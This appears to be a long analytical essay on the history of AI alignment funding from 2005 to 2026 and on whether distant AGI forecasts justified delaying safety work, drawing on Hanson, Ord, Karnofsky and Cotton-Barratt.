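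In 2015 Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million to FLI for research grants. FLI received more than 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, over fifty times what Farquhar estimated the whole field had spent in 2014. He assumed that grant holders spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016. If they had received all of Musk's gift, $3.7 million of it would have gone on research in 2016, slightly more than the entire increase in the field's spending. The gift probably accounted for less of the increase than this, since companies were also spending more, but it could still explain much of the growth.

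The large number of applications also weakens the idea that there was no research to fund, at least by 2015. In 2011 SIAI's staff had been unable to say what they would do with much more money, but four years later hundreds of research teams submitted proposals. Some applicants were presumably relabelling work they already wanted to do, and a proposal doesn't guarantee useful results. It is harder to say whether a similar gift would have attracted these teams in 2005, when neural networks were still out of favour and the warnings came mostly from outside the field.

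The experts' public position had changed too. In January 2015, FLI released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in the revival of neural networks. GiveWell was unsure how many of them meant to endorse research on loss of control. It thought their endorsement would be a reason to take the problem more seriously, but that it would also be worrying if they had signed without thinking about it, because the people best placed to examine the danger might not be doing so.

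This came close to the consensus that Karnofsky had asked for in 2011. After it appeared, his organisation, GiveWell, changed its conclusion, and in August 2015 it said that plausible risks, extreme uncertainty and enormous stakes together favoured preparing. The change suggests that Karnofsky's stated reasons had been his real ones.

In that overview, GiveWell did count distance as a drawback. It thought the largest risks were probably still at least a couple of decades away, so others might do the most important work later and make early efforts redundant. It weighed this against the one-in-ten chance that many researchers gave to human-level AI within ten years, and the time it takes to build a research field. GiveWell still came to support the cause in the same document.

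Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, then became the main donor. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple's early interest in AI came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to help others. They gave FLI $1 million, and their foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

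GiveWell did not open until 2007, and Good Ventures did not open until 2011. Alignment may have been neglected in the mid-2000s partly because the people who later paid for the work had not yet started looking for causes to fund, or had not yet made their money.

### Funding in 2024–26

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, reported its recent spending in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* in September 2026. The table shows her figures beside Farquhar's, with a gap between them because the two sources cover different years.

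| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Estimated spending by the whole field |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same, as a forecast |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, as expected in September |

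Coefficient alone committed about 200 times as much in 2025 as Farquhar thought the whole field had spent in 2014. But the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because Farquhar counted money as researchers spent it, whereas Coefficient counts what it has promised, sometimes for several years ahead. Its recent grants include $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Counted when promised, the $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 would alone have been nearly three times Farquhar's forecast for that year. Field-building, which includes training and recruiting new researchers, also covers much more than research.

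Even for one funder in one year, the total depends on what is counted. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that Coefficient's public database shows $324.3 million in 2025 from its fund for AI. Adding its fund for other opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk brings the total to $409 million. Oehlsen's own figure was $351 million.

Manifund's figures for all the funders it lists add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected total of about $1.9 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give through one another, and many of the figures are best guesses. They exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

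The second-largest entry for 2026 is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in total this year, but Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes health as a major focus. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biological threats and the safety of young users, so not all of the $250 million is for the alignment problem.

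### Shorter forecasts or more money?

Oehlsen gave two reasons for the growth. The first was that many experts, and she herself, had come to expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within the next few years. She mentioned rapid technical progress, the revenue of leading AI companies and the rise of AI systems that program on their own. Coefficient, a major funder, was thus saying that forecasts affect how much it gives, so longer forecasts would presumably have led it to give less. But she also thought most of its work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer.

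The second reason was that Coefficient expected a wave of new money from other donors and wanted organisations to be ready to use it.

Other figures suggest that a good deal of the growth had little to do with AI forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the foundation's total giving rose by over 50% that year. If its AI safety giving had risen by 50%, it would have reached $252 million. The remaining $99 million, a little over half of the actual increase, needs an explanation specific to AI. Yet Coefficient's grants for biosecurity grew just as fast, from $30 million to $65 million. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison, because fear of AI-designed diseases is one reason for funding it.

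Malaria is a better comparison. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures are also speeding up their giving to global health, with $2 billion for malaria alone. They expect more philanthropic money to become available and want to create opportunities for future donors. The case for funding malaria prevention doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, so the growth in AI safety funding is partly the result of rich donors giving more across causes.

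Progress in AI is creating some of those donors, which makes the two causes hard to separate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of safety funding to stock-market listings by AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any significant return could go to charity. When AI companies do well, people expect powerful AI sooner, and some donors have more money to give. Funding would therefore rise as forecasts shortened, even if the forecasts didn't influence any donor.

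Survey medians are a poor guide to what funders believe. In June 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute still gave a median of 2050 for AGI, though the definition was stricter than in earlier surveys. Oehlsen was responding to other experts and to what she had seen herself.

### How much distant dates can explain

If forecasts in 2005 had given much earlier dates and nothing else had changed, SIAI would still have had few staff, weak management, little academic standing and no clear plan for spending millions of dollars. So Karnofsky probably would not have recommended it. SIAI would still probably have raised more money, because some donors respond to an early date, as Tallinn did, and more AI researchers might have examined the problem.

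In 2014 and 2015, forecasts stayed at about 2050 while the field gained a detailed book, the support of famous researchers and a gift of $10 million, and spending doubled each year. This supports the other explanations for the earlier low funding but somewhat overstates their importance, because visible progress in AI helped win over the researchers and made the danger feel closer.

On this evidence, distant forecasts contributed to the low funding but were probably not the largest cause. They may have done more harm by discouraging researchers than by discouraging donors directly, because the resulting shortage of respected researchers gave donors another reason to stay away. Climate research also suggests that distance alone does not prevent funding. By 2005 governments had funded large climate research programmes for years, although many of the worst projected harms lay in the second half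 of the century. But climate research, unlike AI safety, had established university departments and decades of measurements.

To separate the causes more cleanly, researchers could show grant-makers descriptions of a risk and of an organisation working on it, randomly varying the expected date, the organisation's credentials and its support from experts. If the date made little difference to how much the grant-makers would give, distant forecasts would be a weak explanation for the low funding. Coefficient could also use its own records to compare what its staff believed about dates each year with the grants they recommended.

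Neither test would show what donors thought in 2005. The best evidence of that would be SIAI's fundraising correspondence from before 2010, particularly the replies from people who declined to donate.

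## Does a distant danger justify starting later?

A distant danger justifies putting off some work, chiefly detailed research on how to control machines that nobody yet knows how to build. It is a much weaker reason to put off recruiting people, raising money or working out which questions matter, because those efforts do more good the earlier they begin. When to start depends on how long the work will take as well as when the danger will arrive.

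Most of the careful arguments on this subject date from 2014 or later, so they cannot explain why people waited in 2005, but they can help readers judge whether waiting made sense.

### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the danger from AI with Yudkowsky in the 2000s, has made the fullest case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point. But he argued that people would know more about it later, and that resources saved now would give them more to work with then. He concluded that anyone who wants to start early needs a special reason.

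Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thought it would have been silly to found a field to study such things then, and that people should wait to build a field until just before they need it.

He also doubted that anyone can do much useful safety work without a design to examine. Engineers study accidents that have never happened, but they need plans to do this. Before building a nuclear power plant, they ask what would follow if a particular pipe burst, or if a pipe burst and a strut broke together, and then they change the plans. Hanson (2015) had made a related point in his grant application to FLI, *Detailed Description of "AI as Software Broad Analysis"*, where he argued that AI safety solutions should depend on context, so learning more about the context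 helps people target them.

This is a strong form of the argument for starting later, and the history of AI gives it some support. Someone designing safeguards for the leading AI systems in 2005 would have designed them around hand-built features, which neural networks began to replace in 2012.

The people who build AI also have their own reasons to keep control of it. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) compared AI systems to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter, yet people mostly keep them in check through law, competition, social norms and politics. Anyone who loses control of an organisation may lose what they invested in it and face lawsuits and retaliation. Hanson expected AI's makers to be careful for the same reasons, and saw little need for everyone else to worry decades or centuries ahead.

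A comment on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a 2019 Less Wrong post, summarizes the case for waiting. The commenter writes that if people will know a lot more later, and can trade today's resources for a lot more resources later, "the temptation to wait should be strong". The commenter was almost certainly Hanson, because someone in the thread reminds him of a Twitter poll in the post he is defending, and Hanson's 2017 post contains that poll.

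Hanson also worried that early alarms would make later ones harder to believe. He said in 2019 that enthusiasts had been announcing for fifty years that it was time to colonise space, and people had learned to discount them. When the right time does come, the public may react too late. The early dates that Yudkowsky and Voss gave for human-level AI show that this worry was reasonable.

Even so, Hanson thought someone should always follow the problem closely enough to tell everyone else when to start. He thought 100 people would probably be enough, and that ten might be. Hardly anyone was paid to do such work in the mid-2000s, so the effort fell short even of what a leading advocate of waiting considered adequate.

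### When waiting is risky

Hanson accepted that waiting would be a mistake if "foom" were likely. Foom is an intelligence explosion in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Nobody could correct such an AI afterwards or be sure when it would appear, so the safety work would have to be done beforehand. He thought foom unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements.

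Even if human-level AI is expected to be very distant, it matters a great deal whether progress comes in jumps or small steps. Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. Suppose the expected wait is 200 years. If AI could arrive in one jump, with the same 0.5% chance every year, the chance of it arriving in the next thirty years would be about 14%. Hanson granted that people would then have reason to act. But if progress is steady and the field is only halfway there, the actual wait might be 200 years, give or take 10%, and the chance of AI within thirty years would be close to zero.

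Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought that Hanson's very long forecast explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI. It does seem to explain their disagreement about building a field, since Hanson agreed that a field should be ready when people need it. It seems to explain less of his argument about designs, which would apply even if AI were twenty years away.

The Less Wrong post gave several reasons for urgency that do not depend on foom. Making an AI share human values adds a design constraint that could make it much more expensive to build and run. If unaligned machines came first, aligned ones might never catch up. AIs might also gain control of the economy over a period that was slow by their standards but quick by ours. And a superintelligent machine might manipulate people's beliefs and values, so even someone whose property was legally secure would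 need an equally capable, aligned AI for protection.

Hanson replied that what matters is whether people get enough warning and can move resources to the problem fast enough. He thought the AI industry could do this. One reader pointed out that people at DeepMind and OpenAI had already noticed the problem and started working on it, and asked what further sign the industry should wait for.

Much of the thread was about whether spending more money later could make up for starting late. Hanson thought it mostly could. Another reader doubted this, because scientific fields that received a thousand times the resources had not progressed a thousand times faster. Someone else compared alignment to the discovery of general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that even fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as quickly.

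Another commenter suggested a rough rule from software development, that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. On that rule, a job that takes ten people thirty years would take a hundred people fifteen years and a thousand people ten. The commenter made an exception for problems that a small team could solve with a single breakthrough, like public-key encryption. Many teams can try to solve such a problem independently, and a hundred of them have nearly a hundred times one team's chance of succeeding in a given year, provided that chance is small. How safely people can wait therefore depends partly on whether alignment is more like a single discovery or a long project with interdependent parts.

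Hanson's main opponent in the thread noted that researchers cannot save their labour for later. Doing no alignment work today does not produce an extra researcher in twenty years. Donors can save money, but once the danger is obvious there will be plenty of money anyway and too few people able to use it.

Later events support this. An investment of $100,000 in 2005, earning 7% a year, would have grown to about $414,000 by 2026, or 0.04% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit this year. The same $100,000 given to SIAI in 2005 would have roughly doubled the money it had at the end of that year. A donor could not have known how much money would come later, and doubling SIAI's funds would have achieved little if SIAI had spent them badly.

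The same opponent thought that the safest approaches to alignment might depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, and that anyone who waited for a clear ten-year warning would have almost no hope of solving them in time. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected people to do most of the useful work on real systems. If the philosophical work does take a century, people should start now even if Hanson is right that AI is a century away.

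Another reader drew a different conclusion from Hanson's own assumptions. If AI arrives slowly, people will see the danger coming and spend far more on it, but if it arrives suddenly, only the work done beforehand will count. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should therefore spend today's money preparing for a sudden arrival, because later donors will fund the preparation for a slow one.

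### Ord's five factors

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work belong early and which belong late. In July 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, identified five factors that change the value of an hour's work according to when someone does it. (Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.)

| Factor | Favours | Kind of work it matters for most |
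|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Later | Research on one particular danger or solution |
| Course setting | Earlier | Finding out which problems and methods deserve effort |
| Self-improvement | Earlier | Training people and strengthening organisations |
| Growth | Earlier | Recruiting people, and raising and investing money |
| Serial depth | Earlier | Deep research whose steps must follow one another |

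Ord used "nearsightedness" to mean that people see a danger less clearly the further away it is. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that another danger was worse, that she had worked on the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. If she had waited, she could have made a better choice about what to work on.

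Course setting favours early work because a movement heading the wrong way wastes more the longer it continues. Ord's example was a movement that trains specialists to fight one danger when it needs people with more general skills.

Self-improvement is worth more when it happens early, because there is more time to use it. A university degree, for example, is worth more at the start of a career than near the end. Better management helps an organisation in the same way, as long as the improvement lasts and takes little effort to maintain. SIAI's poor management, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012, would have done less damage if someone had fixed it in 2005.

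Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord estimated that money earning a few per cent a year above inflation could buy twice as much work after two or three decades. He thought recruiting could do far better, and that an early hour spent building a movement might well produce a hundred hours of work later. But growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

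Serial depth is the only one of the five factors that favours doing technical research early for its own sake. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are, and some research may also have to be done in sequence. Ord was less certain of this factor than of any other. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and he could not say how far ahead safety research would need to start. The commenter who compared alignment to general relativity was in effect arguing that alignment had a large serial depth.

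Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both figures were right, an hour of recruiting could be worth a hundred hours of specific research. He offered the figures as guesses and did not derive them from data. He suggested that over the coming decades the best career advice might shift from building the movement, to accumulating flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

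He allowed some exceptions. Early research can show whether a danger is credible, persuade mainstream academics to take it seriously, and keep a movement going when its members might otherwise lose interest. On this reasoning, a good technical paper in 2005 could have been valuable because of the people it attracted, even if its results proved useless. SIAI particularly needed academic credibility, since Karnofsky cited experts' indifference as one reason for not recommending it.

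Ord's case for delaying specific research relied on his conclusion that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median estimates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were 2040 and 2050. One reader asked whether 25 to 35 years was really a long time. A stronger objection is that the survey's median estimate for a 10% chance was 2022, only eight years after Ord was writing.

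The reader also argued that people who start early do a larger share of the total work, which matters if AI arrives before most of the work gets done. Someone replied that the early workers would simply take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everybody else, so the two effects should cancel. There would be a real gain if early work caused more people to join the field, but the person who replied doubted that this was how AI safety grew. (If it was, that would be an example of what Ord called growth.)

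### Working back from the arrival date

The table below shows the latest year alignment work could start and still be ready by each median date in FHI's 2011 poll, given a lead time of ten or thirty years. Both lead times are illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

| Chance that AI has arrived | Date | Latest start, if the work takes 10 years | Latest start, if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
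| 10% | 2028 | 2018 | 1998 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 2020 |
| 90% | 2150 | 2140 | 2120 |

Someone who expects AI in 2050 and thinks alignment will take thirty years should start by 2020. Starting in 2020 gives them only a 50% chance of finishing in time. To reduce the chance of being late to 10%, they would have had to start in 1998, two years before SIAI was founded.

The lead time affects these start dates about as much as the forecast does. Increasing the lead time from ten years to thirty makes every start date twenty years earlier, while planning for 2028 instead of 2050 makes it twenty-two years earlier.

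The same forecasts also give a rough idea of how risky delay is. The next table shows the chance that AI arrives before the work is finished. The calculation treats the poll's three medians as one person's view and spreads the probability evenly between the dates.

| Work starts in | If it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2% | 23% |
| 2020 | 14% | 50% |
| 2040 | 50% | 58% |

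If alignment work takes ten years, waiting from 2005 until 2020 to start raises the chance of finishing too late from 2% to 14%. That increase might be acceptable in return for knowing much more about the machines. If the work takes thirty years, the same delay raises the chance from 23% to 50%.

These calculations assume that the work takes equally long whenever it begins. Hanson would reject that assumption, because he expects later researchers to have better tools and real systems to study. Suppose alignment would take thirty years if people started in 2005 but only ten if they started in 2025. Both groups would finish in 2035, but the second would have worked twenty fewer years. Waiting doesn't delay the finish as long as each year of delay shortens the work by at least a year. That is plausible for testing safeguards on a working system, which nobody could do in 2005, but hard to believe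 for training researchers or making discoveries that each depend on the last.

### Planning with an uncertain date

Ord returned to the subject in 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which put much more weight on uncertainty. He argued that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late forecasts. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and a hundred years after he wrote. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

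He also described how attitudes have changed, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner. Before ChatGPT, people with short forecasts expected AGI in ten to twenty years and wanted to start at once because preparing could take a long time. People with long forecasts saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty years and thought it premature to work on controlling it. To justify waiting, they would also have needed to believe that the work would take less than thirty years, or that nobody could usefully begin it yet.

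Ord warned policymakers against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot ignore the risk, even though the experts think an eruption is unlikely. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be possible. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it less likely.

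Ord recommended that governments, universities and civil society give the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. But he suspected that people already working on AI safety might have given it too much weight and were neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, needs about five years to have a real effect. Ord saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive in that time, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time once they accounted for the chance of AI arriving first.

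He sounds different on one point from his 2014 essay, which mostly advised leaving direct research until later. He now says that direct work on AI safety has extra value if done today, because the field is probably more neglected now than it will be in future. His concern about credibility is also closer to Hanson's now. He expects people who gave the impression that AI was imminent to lose influence if it takes a long time to arrive, so he advises against saying things that would then look discredited.

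Ord does not know whether the race against AI is "a sprint or a marathon", but thinks time matters either way. With his median estimate of 2038, people could start ten years of work as late as 2028 and still have an even chance of finishing first, but they would have had to start thirty years of work by 2008.

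## Was early work cheap insurance?

Early alignment work was cheap, and even a tiny reduction in the risk would have justified the cost. It is harder to say whether a few million dollars could have achieved that much. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the returns to further work diminished. The formal models of this question date from 2015 or later. In the 2000s, supporters had rougher arguments, and some asked for less money than one might expect.

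### The arguments of 2004 to 2011

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that Richard Posner, in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, used the value that economists put on a human life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid threats to human existence. This kind of argument applies to any such threat and doesn't depend on AI arriving soon.

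SIAI's main early statement was *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in August 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that early money was needed because people take so long to train. He cited a "ten-year rule" that nobody achieves outstanding performance in any field without at least ten years of effort. The knowledge needed for Friendly AI was scattered across subjects from decision theory to evolutionary biology, and no university course combined them. People who could make progress would therefore have to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them.

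However, he wanted multi-year grants for promising young scientists who had become interested in the problem on their own, not a huge programme. If the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for Friendly AI, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, without any real interest in the problem, and produce "a mess of false solutions". The grants he wanted would take "considerably more funding than presently exists", but SIAI had so little money at the time that this could still have been a modest sum.

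Yudkowsky also answered the claim that nobody could usefully start work yet. He took it seriously, but pointed out that being unable to work on a problem doesn't make it go away. If researchers really couldn't start yet, he argued, they needed to find a way to do so as fast as possible.

SIAI made a more cautious case four years later. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) conceded that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within the next few decades. But they couldn't rule out unforeseen advances, and with so much at stake they thought it best to allow for AI arriving in the medium term. They also conceded that the risk would become easier to reduce as advanced AI came closer, so they recommended starting with work "whose benefits will compound over time", such as theoretical research on AI that keeps its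 goals while rewriting itself, models of how AI might develop, and better forecasting methods.

Anna Salamon tried to put numbers on the case at SIAI's 2009 Singularity Summit, in a talk about back-of-the-envelope calculations. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who found the exercise rather silly, wrote that she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives affected at about 7 billion. Multiplying the two gives 490 million expected deaths. She concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks, and should fund AI research and SIAI.

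In the recording of the talk, Salamon estimates that every $100 of funding would save something like 800 lives, or eight lives per dollar. At that rate, about $61 million would prevent all 490 million expected deaths and remove the whole risk, so the estimate could at best apply to the first few dollars. Some readers of Less Wrong thought that a calculation with such an answer was probably wrong.

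A 2011 post on the same site, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, reached a similar result by a different method. It assumed a 10% risk from AI, and that a hundred good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of AI researchers who did not take safety seriously but could be convinced, which would remove 30% of the risk. The $10 million would then cut the risk by three percentage points. The post gives the result as a little over two lives saved per dollar, counting only people then alive, but its inputs give 21 lives per dollar.

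The post's writer was "instantly suspicious" of such a large number. A commenter on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* stressed that SIAI did not endorse the model, and doubted that convincing 30% of researchers would make the world nearly 30% safer. That was the weakest step, because nobody had any evidence of how much a paper reduces the chance of a catastrophe, while the number of people alive and the cost of a paper are easy to check.

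### Why "insurance" is a loose word

Alignment research is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, as repairing a house's wiring makes a fire less likely. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called this kind of spending "self-protection", to separate it from buying insurance, which pays out after a loss. Alignment research can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe, and nobody would be left to compensate if everyone died.

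The difference affects how much someone should pay. Families sensibly buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss, because it pays out when they most need the money. If research fails to prevent a catastrophe, the donor has lost the money and suffers the catastrophe too. Caution is therefore a weaker reason to fund research than to insure a house, and the case for funding it has to depend on how much it reduces the risk.

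Insurers know roughly how often houses burn, but nobody in 2005 had comparable records for AI, so the arguments of the time relied on guesses.

The insurance comparison is still useful in one respect, because a family whose house never burns down hasn't wasted its premiums. Early alignment work should likewise be judged by what people could reasonably have believed when they paid for it, whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous or to come early.

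### A break-even example

How much would early work have had to achieve to be worth its cost? The numbers below are purely illustrative.

A donor spends $10 million on alignment. There is a 10% chance that human-level AI comes early enough for this work to matter, and a 5% chance that it then kills everyone, so the risk is 0.5%. The loss is counted as only 300 million lives, roughly the population of the United States in 2005, with each life valued at $10 million, close to the figure American government agencies use.

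The total loss would be $3,000 trillion, and 0.5% of that is $15 trillion. Dividing $10 million by $15 trillion gives about 0.0000007, so the spending pays for itself if it removes more than about 7 parts in 10 million of the risk. That threshold equals one expected life saved, since a life is valued at $10 million here.

The next table changes the inputs. Each row except the last changes one number and leaves the others alone.

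| Change to the example | Share of the risk the work must remove, in parts per million |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| The work costs $100 million | 7 |
| The chance that AI comes early is 1% | 7 |
| The chance that it then kills everyone is 0.1% | 33 |
| Each life is worth $1 million | 7 |
| The loss covers 7 billion lives | 0.03 |
| The four unfavourable changes together | 33,000 |

None of the four unfavourable changes makes the threshold look demanding on its own. If all four apply, however, the work has to remove more than 3% of the risk, and a donor would want some evidence that it could.

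Delay matters less than one might expect. If the catastrophe is thirty years away and the donor could earn 7% a year in the meantime, the threshold rises from 0.7 to about 5 parts per million.

A bigger problem is that breaking even is a low standard for a charity, because donors can often save lives for far less than $10 million each. If a health charity could save a life for, say, $5,000, the $10 million would save 2,000 people. To match that, alignment work would have to remove 57 parts per million of the risk, more than eighty times the original threshold, even though the calculation now counts all 7 billion people in the world.

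The work could also do harm. Publicity about powerful AI might attract people who want to build it, and SIAI's staff worried about releasing knowledge of how to build AGI. When the stakes are this large, a small increase in the risk matters as much as an equally small reduction. A donor therefore needs some reason besides the size of the danger to believe that the work is more likely to help than to hurt.

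### Karnofsky's objection

Supporters of almost any project could claim that it removes one part in a million of a risk, so this kind of reasoning seems to justify almost anything. Holden Karnofsky called the problem "Pascal's Mugging" in 2010, and in 2011 he gave it a mathematical form in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. His targets included people who said that charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

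He began by noting that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. A beer-rating website accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 each, to every beer's real ones. Under that rule, three perfect reviews produce a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a "prior", meaning what someone believes before seeing the particular evidence.

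Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. A donor starts with a prior about how much good such actions usually do, then combines it with the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, each gets a weight of one divided by its variance, a measure of spread.

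Suppose the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims the value is X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate has a weight of 1/X², so the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). Above 1, larger claims lead to smaller adjusted values. A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

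This correction is far harsher than most people would make. Someone who thinks a claim is 99.99% likely to be wrong might multiply it by 0.0001 and feel very conservative. For a claim of one million, that leaves 100, whereas the formula leaves one millionth.

Karnofsky admitted that the formula is hard to use for charities. The beer website can calculate the average rating of all its beers, but nobody knows how much good the average charitable project does, or which projects to compare a given one with. He relied on intuition for his prior and said he trusted his informal objections more than the formal framework.

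### Replies to Karnofsky

Toby Ord agreed in the comments that donors should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, and said his organisation already did so informally. But he disagreed about the prior's shape, writing that the right distribution in cases like Pascal's Mugging is neither normal nor log-normal (a lopsided version of the normal curve). The shape matters because enormous effects are practically impossible under a normal distribution. If a few actions do have such effects, donors should discount large claims much less than a normal prior implies.

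Ord also thought that Karnofsky was criticising badly calculated expected values, not the principle of maximising expected value. Amodei replied that the objection was practical but still very general, because explicit calculations are usually so hard to do properly that intuition and rules of thumb work better.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it came from the top 5% of charities doing this work. A typical one would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ only by a factor of ten. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong Way Reductions* (2019) later criticised Bayesian corrections of this kind, including Karnofsky's.

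The formula also gives odd results when the stakes are large and well known. Suppose one flood wall protects ten people and another protects a million, and engineers are equally unsure whether each will hold. The error in the estimated number of lives saved is much bigger for the second wall because more people live behind it, so Karnofsky's formula could rank it below the first. A sensible planner would apply scepticism to whether each wall will hold, then multiply by the undisputed number of people behind it.

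For AI, too, most of the doubt is about whether the work reduces the risk. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to reject figures such as eight lives per dollar, which depend on treating a guess about that effect as a measurement. It is less damaging to the break-even example, which only requires the effect to exceed a threshold. But a donor who thinks a project is as likely to harm as to help has no reason to believe it exceeds even a tiny threshold. The break-even test is also little help in choosing between proposals, because supporters of so many could claim that theirs pass.

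### Uncertain dates and a growing field

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for FHI, argued that other things being equal, people should prefer to do work early and to work on dangers that might come early. His reasons were that nobody knows when the dangers will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later.

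He compared work aimed at two cases, one in which human-level AI arrives within twenty years and one in which it arrives in twenty to seventy years. Almost everyone thought the later case more likely. But if AI came soon, only the people already working on safety would have had a chance to prepare, whereas the later case would get decades of additional work.

The value of a little extra work on either case is the chance that the case occurs, multiplied by the chance that the extra work makes the difference. To estimate the second factor, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work. He thought this assumption was reasonable when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is. Each doubling of the work then raises the chance by the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One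 more year of work therefore raises the chance about a hundred times as much when the total is 10 as when it is 1,000.

Several FHI researchers supplied estimates for the comparison.

| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "soon" divided by probability of "later" | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to "soon" divided by its relevance to "later" | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
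| Total work "later" will have received divided by total for "soon" | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on "later" divided by work already done on "soon" | 3 | 1 to 10 |

In his first model, extra work today has no effect on how much work others do. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival comes out about three times as valuable as work aimed at a later one, even though an early arrival is much less likely.

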